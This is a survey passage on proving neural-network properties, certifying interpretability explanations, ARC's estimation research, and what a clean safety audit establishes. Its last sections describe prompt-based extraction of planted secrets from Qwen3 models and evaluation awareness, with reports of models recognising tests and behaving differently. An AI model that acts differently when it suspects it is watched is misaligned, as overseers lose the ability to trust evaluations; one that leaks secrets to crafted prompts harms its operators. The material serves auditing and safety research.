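*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) suggests proving the property for a smaller network instead. Suppose two units always produce values between 0.2 and 0.3 for inputs in the region, and a unit in the next layer multiplies these values by 2 and −1 before adding them. Together the two units contribute between 0.1 and 0.4. The smaller network omits both units and allows any contribution in this range, so each input has a set of possible outputs, which includes the original network's output.

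The complete certificate has two parts. One is an ordinary proof tree showing that the smaller network never reaches the forbidden region. The other shows that the smaller network allows everything the original can do, so the result also holds for the original. If the smaller network does reach the forbidden region, the failure may come only from the ranges, so the verifier has to restore some detail and try again.

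Elboher and colleagues expect much shorter proofs, but they leave implementing and evaluating the method for later. The ranges lose information about how the units' values vary together, so the method will help only where a property holds by a large enough margin.

### The largest networks with proofs

The digit classifier is the largest network in these experiments. It has seven layers of 250 ReLUs, or about 575,000 parameters if it is fully connected and reads 28 × 28 pixel images. Isac and colleagues included all the VNN-COMP benchmarks on which the proof-producing version of Marabou "reasonably scales", so as of 2026 about 1,750 ReLUs is the largest published size for proofs of this kind. The researchers split each robustness question into nine queries, one for each wrong digit, and all nine must be proved to show that the network is robust for one image. The most successful method proved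 only 122 of the 189 queries within five hours each.

Verifiers that don't produce such proofs handle much larger networks. The experiments in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, about 25 to 55 times as many. α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from propagating linear bounds through the network on graphics processors. A proof of its result would have to justify each linear approximation. Isac and colleagues plan to support methods of this general type but expect this to be more complicated than their work so far.

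### Real numbers and computer numbers

All these proofs assume that the network calculates with real numbers, but in practice it rounds after almost every operation. An exact checker doesn't remove this problem, because it checks the real-number version of the network.

A proof about a network in real arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on a computer. In an extreme example, a network adds 16,777,216 to its input, applies ReLU and subtracts 16,777,216 again. In real arithmetic, every input between 0.9 and 1 comes out unchanged, so the output is provably never below 0.9. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the network returns 0 for all of these inputs.

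Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. A tiny error still matters if the proof leaves only a small margin between the network's outputs and the forbidden region. One remedy is to enlarge the forbidden region by more than the largest possible rounding error, but that requires a proven limit on the error for the software and hardware in use. The order in which a processor adds numbers can change the result, so the limit has to hold for every order it might use.

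Recent standards make the gap easier to see but don't close it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new standard language for verification queries, includes a formal definition of networks over the real numbers, written in the proof assistant Agda. *TorchLean* (2026) lets people define a network in Lean and check outside certificates against that definition, but it doesn't treat the fast code that runs the network as verified. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that VNN-COMP's fixed software versions can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

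### What a region can't describe

An aircraft controller's inputs are measurements such as distance and speed, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation by giving a range for each. Few requirements for a language model can be written this way. Proving that "the model never helps someone build a weapon" would require defining an input region that contains every relevant request and an output region that contains every helpful answer, and nobody knows how to describe either with inequalities.

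Narrower properties are easier to write down. For example, one could require that a certain word never be the most likely next word after any prompt of 20 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 such prompts, too many to test one by one. The property also covers only one step of an answer that may take thousands of steps. Marabou's proof rules are for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. Most language models also use smooth functions, such as the exponential, so proofs about these models would need new rules.

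The safeNLP benchmark shows what verifiers can do with text so far. A separate program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Marabou then verifies a network with 128 ReLUs that sorts these numbers into two classes. The proof covers a box around the numbers for known sentences. Most points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and the proof doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside it.

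## What could certify an explanation of how a network works?

The proofs in the previous section are about what a network does, but interpretability researchers also want to know how the network does it. Their explanations often name a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe produces a certain behaviour, such as recognising the digit 7. They usually test such a claim by patching the rest of the network, which means replacing its values with constants, such as 0 or an average. They then compare the circuit's output with that of the full network.

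The claim is that the circuit and the network agree on every input of a certain kind. One disagreement refutes it, but agreement on a thousand test images doesn't prove that they agree on the remaining inputs. To make the claim precise enough to prove, its author has to specify which inputs it covers, how closely the outputs must agree, and what replaces the rest of the network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

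The first direct attempt at such a proof used a very small task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4). Each network began from a different random starting point, or seed. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

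Each network has a single attention head, a component that gives every number in the input a weight and passes on a weighted average. The researchers found a simple mechanism in one network, then confirmed it in the others. When a number goes up by 1, its weight grows by a factor of about 3.4. The largest number therefore usually dominates the average, and the head copies it to the output. For the input 5, 20, 41, 12, the weight of 41 is more than 100 billion times that of 20. But 41 would get only about 53% of the total weight if the other three numbers were all 40.

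This explanation doesn't show how often the networks are right, because copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7 and the explanation ignores small contributions from other parts of the network. Gross and colleagues therefore proved theorems showing that, for every network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights gives a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The certificate for a particular network is the theorem's proof together with a record of the calculation. The record can serve this purpose, unlike most records of a program's run, because the theorem guarantees that the result is a valid lower bound.

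The simplest calculation runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works, but it takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. A much shorter calculation uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. The network is right on the input 5, 20, 41, 12 if it is right on every input that contains 41, ends in 12 and has at most one other value, either 5 or 20, in the remaining places. The calculation therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers.

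The shortest calculations use the whole explanation and involve only two numbers at a time. Wherever the explanation leaves a value open, they use the value that would be worst for the network. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies the researchers tried.

| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
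| Combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages (see below) | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two numbers, with two parts of the network simplified | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors from simplifying | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

A small example shows how understanding can improve a bound. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of y + (z − y), where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The answer is −0.1. A calculation that minimises the two terms separately gets 0 and −10.1, because it lets y be 0 in one term and 10 in the other. If it first moves the −y into the first term, it gets 0 and −0.1. To use this trick, one has to know which quantities vary a lot and which hardly vary, and the explanation provides that information. In the table, the trick raises the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

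Gross and colleagues propose judging an explanation by the proof it makes possible. The proof should be short, and its bound should be close to the true accuracy. Their results partly support this proposal. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

The certificate establishes a lower bound of 95.31% on accuracy. Computing this bound takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, but the bound allows for almost 790,000 wrong answers when the networks actually give about 13,000. It also doesn't show which inputs go wrong, so it can't rule out any particular mistake.

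### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was structureless error, the researchers' term for the part of a network's calculation that follows no pattern they can describe. Each piece may be tiny. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1.

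In the Max-of-K networks, the attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, which are tables of numbers. The researchers could replace the product with a much simpler matrix and make only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would make the proof even shorter. The individual errors were still small, but in the worst case they could combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

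Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. They studied only one-layer networks, and the problem would be bigger in larger networks because errors can grow from layer to layer. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees for the worst case.

### Comparing rival explanations

Compact proofs have since helped to settle a disagreement. Two research teams had studied networks that learned to combine rearrangements of a few objects, such as swapping the first two and then reversing the order. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*, the teams' explanations both looked valid but contradicted each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a third explanation and turns all three into proofs about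 accuracy. The third explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. One could measure the accuracy of networks this small by trying every input, so the proofs are useful mainly for evaluating the explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and the ability to make testable predictions. They consider compact proofs a promising approach. Their view isn't entirely independent, because Jaburi wrote part of a proof in the original paper on compact proofs.

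People wrote all of these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main difficulty in applying the method to larger models. The paper explores whether a proof could come from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal activity as a combination of features, each ideally standing for something a person can name. However, a proof based on a crosscoder applies to the original network only if the crosscoder reproduces that network accurately.

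In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this for two similar kinds of stand-in. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a short list of active features, while a transcoder imitates the calculation inside a layer. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a slight rewording they concerned workplace culture. An auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

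The researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after such changes in five small language models. In GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 in place on average, and rephrasing the whole sentence left four or five. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B kept about 17 after a single synonym replacement. These results are counterexamples to the idea that features depend only on meaning, but they don't show whether the autoencoder is at fault, because the model itself may treat the two sentences differently.

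Ladner and Althoff therefore used verification to prove a limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the model within a region that contains the reworded sentences. When they trained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to keep this difference small, the proven limit fell by about 90%. Still, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in place. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

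Their method checks one layer at a time, and the results don't yet combine into a guarantee for the whole model. The proofs also don't cover the features' names, which usually come from an automatic summary of the texts that activate each feature. A stand-in could therefore match the model perfectly and still have a feature with a misleading name.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related method for claims about individual attention heads. Researchers often observe what a head does on a single input, and with this method they try to prove that it does the same on all inputs within a small distance of that one. Some published findings that look equally convincing on single inputs get different results under this test.

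### Circuits that match over a whole region

Two 2026 papers offer different kinds of guarantees for circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. They join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. An ordinary network verifier can then try to prove that the difference between the two outputs never exceeds a set tolerance.

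To find a circuit, their program starts with the full network and tries removing components one at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier confirms that the outputs still match. The researchers compared this with the usual approach, which decides on each removal by testing sample images. They found 100 circuits with each method for each of four image classifiers.

| Images | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
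|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits match throughout the region, but this is guaranteed because the method accepts no others. Most circuits found by sampling matched on the samples but not throughout the region. Fixing this took only a few extra components.

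For these circuits, the rest of the network was set to zero. In another experiment, the researchers required a circuit to work with any values the rest of the network could take for inputs in the region. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zeros met this requirement, depending on the classifier. Circuits found with averages instead of zeros did no better overall.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, gave verdicts without certificates, so a bug like its earlier one with average pooling could make a circuit look better than it is. The classifiers are also small because each decision to remove a component requires a separate verification.

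Even a proof that a circuit matches the network on every input may not identify the network's mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network returns 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and this always equals x₂. One component carries x₂, so that component alone is a circuit that matches the network on every input. But two other components, one that carries x₁ and one that is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, together also give x₂, so they form another matching circuit. The two circuits share no components, and neither contains an unnecessary one. Someone who had proved that either circuit matches the network could mistake it for the only explanation.

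### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Researchers use a set of crocodile pictures to find a circuit for crocodiles, and replacing a few pictures can lead to a different circuit. The method aims to keep only components that don't depend on the exact choice of pictures.

The method deletes each picture with 60% probability, runs an ordinary circuit-finding program on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times with different deletions. The method includes a component in the certified circuit if the results show, with 99.9% confidence, that the program selects it more than 95% of the time.

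Suppose someone replaces one picture. In 60% of the runs, the method would delete the new picture anyway, so those runs stay the same. The replacement can therefore lower the component's chance of selection by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. After two replacements, only 36% of the runs are sure to stay the same, and the chance could drop to 31%. In general, a majority is safe after r changes if pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, where p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required share. With these settings, the default for images, the largest safe r is 1. Larger datasets allow more deletions, and the researchers report guarantees for up to 59 changes.

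The bound doesn't imply Anani and colleagues' stronger claim that the certified circuit itself remains unchanged. If a component's chance of selection fell to 55%, the component would miss the 95% threshold, and repeating the procedure with the new dataset would leave it out.

The method works with much larger networks than verification does. The table compares the two approaches.

| | Hadad and colleagues | Anani and colleagues |
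|---|---|---|
| What may change | The input, within a region | The examples used to find the circuit |
| What the guarantee covers | The circuit's output stays close to the network's | The program still selects each certified component in most runs |
| Evidence | A verifier's answer | Random trials, with 99.9% confidence |
| Models | Small image classifiers | ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 Small |

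On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits of the image classifier ResNet-101 recognised 95% of the pictures with 34% of the network's components, while uncertified circuits recognised 83% with 70%. For the language model GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit solved three test tasks perfectly, but the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer connections.

High accuracy doesn't mean a circuit explains the network. The researchers tested each image circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have got every crocodile right. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits must therefore have disagreed with the network on at least 87% of the pictures. Even if the circuits are better at recognising crocodiles, each disagreement is a counterexample to the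 claim that they reproduce what the network does.

### Reasons that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, has asked whether something weaker than a proof could explain a network. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up 10% of the decimal expansion of π, but if the digit 3 made up 11%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it wasn't a proof.

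The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are made of logic gates that can each be undone, so two different inputs never give the same output. They are unrelated to the circuits that researchers find in neural networks. A reversible circuit C that takes and returns 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

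This would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the possible strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros. Treating them as independent, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^(2n) × 2^(−n)) = e^(−2^n).

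The approximation uses the fact that 1 − x is close to e^(−x) when x is small. For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and we expect 1,024 of them to give an output ending in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. But chance is a very unlikely explanation, even given how many circuits there are. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, with three bits per gate. For n = 20, this gives at most about 2^231,000 circuits, and each has the property by chance with probability about 2^(−1,513,000). We would therefore not expect even one of them to have it by chance alone.

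The conjecture says that there is always a reason that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a checker that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- If the circuit has property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The checker doesn't have to be sound. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The scrambling doesn't depend on the first n bits, so only 2^n cases matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of ending in zeros. The circuit therefore has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The checker has to accept all such circuits that have the property, and it may be unable to tell them apart from those that don't. Advice identifying the untouched bits therefore gives a reason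 why the property might hold, but doesn't prove that it does.

### Why 99% matters

If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would be an ordinary certificate, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

To see why the two statements would be equivalent, we can build a reversible circuit C′ from any logical formula C with n variables. Its input is three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The circuit leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z unless x satisfies C. Running C′ twice restores the original input, so it is reversible.

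When z is all zeros and x satisfies the formula, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates property P. If z is all zeros but x doesn't satisfy the formula, the output ends in n ones. C′ therefore has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (A footnote in ARC's post states the reverse, but the conclusion there requires this version.) A sound checker for property P would give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate, which would make NP equal to coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a checker exists, because a single input is enough to show that a circuit lacks the property.

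A checker that may be wrong about 1% of random circuits has an easier task. Circuits built from formulas as above are extremely unusual, so the checker could be wrong about many of them and still satisfy the conjecture. So someone can believe the conjecture and still expect NP and coNP to differ.

### Doubts about the conjecture

One objection to ARC's principle is that many mathematical facts seem to be true for no short reason. For example, a program may stop after a billion steps, and the only explanation may be the run itself. The principle allows for this because, with enough programs, some will do surprising things by chance. Property P is different because, according to the estimate, it is too unlikely to occur by chance in even one circuit. But the estimate assumes that circuits without recognisable structure behave like random rearrangements, which is close to what the conjecture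 is supposed to capture.

The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. ARC first considered circuits that return 1 for every input, but a checker could identify most of them without any advice by trying a few random inputs. The choice of gates matters too, because a circuit whose gates all turn zeros into zeros will output all zeros when its input is all zeros, so it can't have property P. ARC concedes that there may be other such loopholes. It also thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

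De Bona has shown that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. A circuit is deceptive if it lacks property P but some advice makes the checker accept it. That advice and an input that violates P together form a short certificate that the circuit is deceptive, so recognising deceptive circuits is in NP. Recognising circuits that lack P is NP-complete, so an efficient program can translate any circuit into one that lacks P exactly when the original is deceptive.

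A new checker could then require advice about both the circuit and its translation. Circuits with property P would still pass, because their translations have the property too. A deceptive circuit would pass only if its translation was also deceptive. If at least 10% of deceptive circuits had translations that weren't deceptive, the share of deceptive circuits would fall from 1% to 0.9% or less. After 88 rounds at this rate, the share would be below one in a million.

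The extra assumption is that in every round, some fixed share of the translations is not deceptive. De Bona finds this reasonable but not certain, since translated circuits are a special group and might all have the structure that misleads the checker. Each round can also make the advice much longer, so the argument never reaches 100%. If the assumption holds, anyone who accepts the original conjecture must also accept the stronger one, which gives some reason to doubt both. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but proving that would be very hard because it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP.

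### Competing with random samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a goal that is easier to test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes programs that use a network's weights to estimate its average output, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. If the output is 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe.

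A single ReLU unit shows how this can work. Suppose its input x follows the standard normal distribution and it returns ReLU(2x). A short calculation gives an average output of 2/√(2π), or about 0.798. Estimating the average from 10,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.01.

For rare events, the advantage could be much greater. ARC gives the example of an action that counts as catastrophic only if three conditions are true, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone can show from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the combined probability is 10^(−18). Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10^18.

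ARC's general hypothesis, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a useful explanation at most a constant factor longer than its list of weights. Using this explanation and the time needed for about N runs of the network, an estimator should have a squared error no larger than expected from N random samples. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

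The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning it works from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose the structure suggests an average of 0, and the estimator tries 100 inputs out of 2^n and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2^n, because it doesn't treat those 100 results as evidence about the other inputs.

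These explanations don't have to make sense to people, and they are not certificates. ARC expects to build each one during the network's training, with a program that follows the training and takes about as long. The estimator then uses the program's output without checking it. ARC argues that this is sometimes unavoidable, because training may have happened to select weights with an unusually high average, and the explanation can include this fact but not a short proof of it. Using explanations that the estimator could verify would multiply the time needed by up to the number of weights, so each estimate for a model with a billion weights could take up to a billion times as long.

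The accuracy guarantee would therefore hold on average over the randomness of training. This may be enough for a company monitoring its own models, but an outsider would have to trust the company's account of how it trained the model and produced the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has solved some simple cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* presents methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating how many assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, also from ARC, presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of successive layers of units. The method tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice, without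 running the network.

These networks, however, were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, dealing with what training adds, to be much harder. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the plan still requires tools that recognise structure as it forms during training. It also needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which don't follow a simple formula like the bell curve. ARC has invited outsiders to work on the problem for random networks through a contest, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes.

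### Partial and complete explanations

Most researchers who study the inside of large models work without any guarantees. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) notes that their explanations are often incomplete and that the methods take far more work on large models. An intervention that changes one model's behaviour as intended may fail on another. The review describes a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

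The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect people to fully understand a trained network, because the mathematical structures inside it will generally be far too complicated. ARC notes that almost all other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can follow. ARC instead wants a complete explanation that only a program has to use, which may be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

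## What does an audit that finds nothing establish?

Suppose a company gives a language model a password that it must never reveal. Auditors try thousands of prompts, and the password doesn't appear in any reply. The company wants to conclude that no prompt can extract the password. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies what it would take to justify that conclusion.

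The setup fixes three things in advance: the set of permitted prompts, the rule for choosing the model's words, and a program, called the judge, that checks whether a reply contains the secret. The judge may also detect translated or encoded versions of the secret, but only those it can decode efficiently.

### Ruling out every leak

Suppose first that the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. A leaking prompt is then an ordinary witness that anyone can check by running the model and the judge once. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, which makes ruling one out coNP-complete. Their proof turns any logical formula into a model that treats the prompt as an assignment of truth values and prints the secret exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Certifying that this model never leaks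 means proving the formula unsatisfiable. So unless NP = coNP, no efficient, sound checker can have a short certificate for every model that never leaks.

Since most models choose their tokens partly at random, the company might instead require that no prompt leak more than 1% of the time. One leaking reply shows that the probability is above zero, but it could still be one in a million. This kind of flaw has no obvious short certificate either, because an auditor can name the offending prompt but the checker still has to work out how often it leaks. If a run uses m random bits, finding the exact rate means counting the leaking runs among 2^m possible ones. Even for a single prompt, comparing this count with a limit is complete for PP, a class that contains both NP and coNP. Certifying the limit for all prompts is coNP^PP-complete, so a prompt that breaks the limit would be a usable certificate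 if the checker had a machine that did the counting instantly.

Sampling can replace the counting if there is a clear gap. Suppose we know that either some prompt leaks more than 60% of the time or no prompt leaks more than 40% of the time. The checker can run the named prompt 100 times and see whether it leaks more than 50 times. This gives the wrong answer at most 14% of the time, and more runs make errors rarer. Without a gap, a prompt's leak rate may exceed the limit by too little to detect in any practical number of runs.

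### A model simple enough to certify

These are worst-case results, but certification is easy for some very simple models. One example is a model with a single attention head, where each token in the prompt has a positive weight b and a value v, and the model leaks if the weighted average of the values is above 0.5. The average is the sum of the products bv divided by the sum of the weights. Because the weights are positive, it is above 0.5 exactly when the sum of the terms b(v − 0.5) is above 0.

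Each token now contributes a separate term to the sum, so an algorithm can find the most dangerous prompt one position at a time. A token with weight 1 and value 0.9 contributes 0.4, so it is more dangerous than a token with weight 3 and value 0.6, which contributes 0.3. With 50 positions and two possible tokens for each, there are about 10^15 prompts, but the algorithm needs to compute only 100 terms. If the largest possible sum is 0 or less, no prompt leaks.

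Feng and Stiller extend this method to models with earlier layers that combine neighbouring tokens. The algorithm moves along the prompt and tracks the last few tokens. It stays fast if the stretch of text that can influence each value grows at most logarithmically with the prompt's length. The model must also choose its tokens deterministically from a fixed vocabulary, calculate the average with exact fractions, and use it directly to choose between two answers.

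The method doesn't extend far beyond these restrictions. With two heads side by side, the condition contains two fractions with different denominators, so the most dangerous token in one position depends on the tokens in the others. Certification is then coNP-complete, although it becomes easy again if the result never comes very close to the limit. For two successive layers with one head each, if both can attend to the whole prompt, certification is coNP-complete even when the result stays a reasonable margin away from the limit. Practical language models have many layers with many heads, so this algorithm can't certify them.

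### How often 256 prompts miss a leak

To measure what a limited audit overlooks, Feng and Stiller planted fictitious 16-character secrets in two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse requests for them. Eight secrets, three levels of refusal training and two models gave 48 cases. In each case, they tried all 4,096 prompts that could be made by combining eight choices each for the role, the request, the form of the answer and the circumstances. The models' replies were deterministic. At least one prompt extracted the secret in 30 cases.

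Suppose an auditor had tried only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random. This is one prompt in 16, so the auditor would leave out any particular leaking prompt with probability 15/16. With k leaking prompts, the chance of leaving out all of them is roughly (15/16)^k. (The exact chance is slightly lower, because once the auditor has left out one leaking prompt, the next has a slightly better chance of selection.)

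| Leaking prompts among the 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 50 | 4% |

The exact chance of missing the leak completely averages 41.06% over the 30 leaking cases, so the auditor would expect to miss it in about 12 of them. Most of these misses come from 13 cases with seven or fewer leaking prompts. Four cases had only one leaking prompt, and the auditor would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

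The researchers also tried a rule that favours prompts resembling those that have already leaked. With 256 prompts per case, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random choice. But it still missed the leak completely in about 43% of the cases, because it can't guide the search until it finds a first leaking prompt.

Even a complete check applies only to the exact conditions tested. When the researchers ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 cases leaked instead of 30. The extra case had a single leaking prompt, which didn't leak when run alone. Grouping can change the rounding inside a network and so occasionally change a reply. Of the 2,658 combinations of prompt and case that leaked under at least one condition, 342 leaked under only one. An exact repeat of the one-at-a-time test reproduced every reply.

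### What 3,000 clean tests mean

Auditors usually can't try every prompt, but clean tests can still put an upper limit on the average failure rate. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that N tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−3), or 5%, when p is 3/N. At any higher failure rate, the auditors would have had at least about a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper limit. The exact value, which Feng and Stiller also give, is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). The probability that the true rate is below 3/N need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a flaw was before the audit.

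After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the audit can't rule out many higher numbers. If the system failed once in 10,000 uses, 3,000 tests would still find no failures 74% of the time, and ten million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in ten million uses, the auditors would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

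The limit also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If their judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N. If the 3,000 prompts are small variations on 30 templates, they may provide little more information than 30 independent tests, for which the limit is 10%.

The most important assumption is that the auditors draw their prompts from the same mix that users will send. The limit then applies to the average over this mix, not to the worst prompt in it. A prompt that extracts the password every time is compatible with a limit of 0.1%, as long as it makes up less than 0.1% of the mix.

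### When tests don't resemble use

A flaw may have a trigger that is absent from the tests but becomes common later, such as the name of a product that didn't exist at the time. Some users also look for failures on purpose. If one prompt in 4,096 leaks a secret, someone who picks a prompt at random has a 0.02% chance of getting it, but someone who knows the right prompt gets it every time and can tell others. The limit from random tests doesn't apply to users who choose prompts for their effect.

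With AI models, the test can also change the result, because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would have behaved differently outside a test.

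Anthropic tried to measure how often its models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the company's automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, it found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

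Models can behave differently in tests than in real use, and it isn't obvious in which direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect such models to behave better in tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

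A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't, but any bad behaviour has still happened, even if the model suspected a test. In their study of the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Redwood Research argues that a clean assessment is stronger evidence when the model is worse at evading detection. Auditors can measure some of the relevant abilities, such as noticing tests or controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers misalignment that shows up everywhere separately from misalignment that depends on the context. The limitations it lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find.

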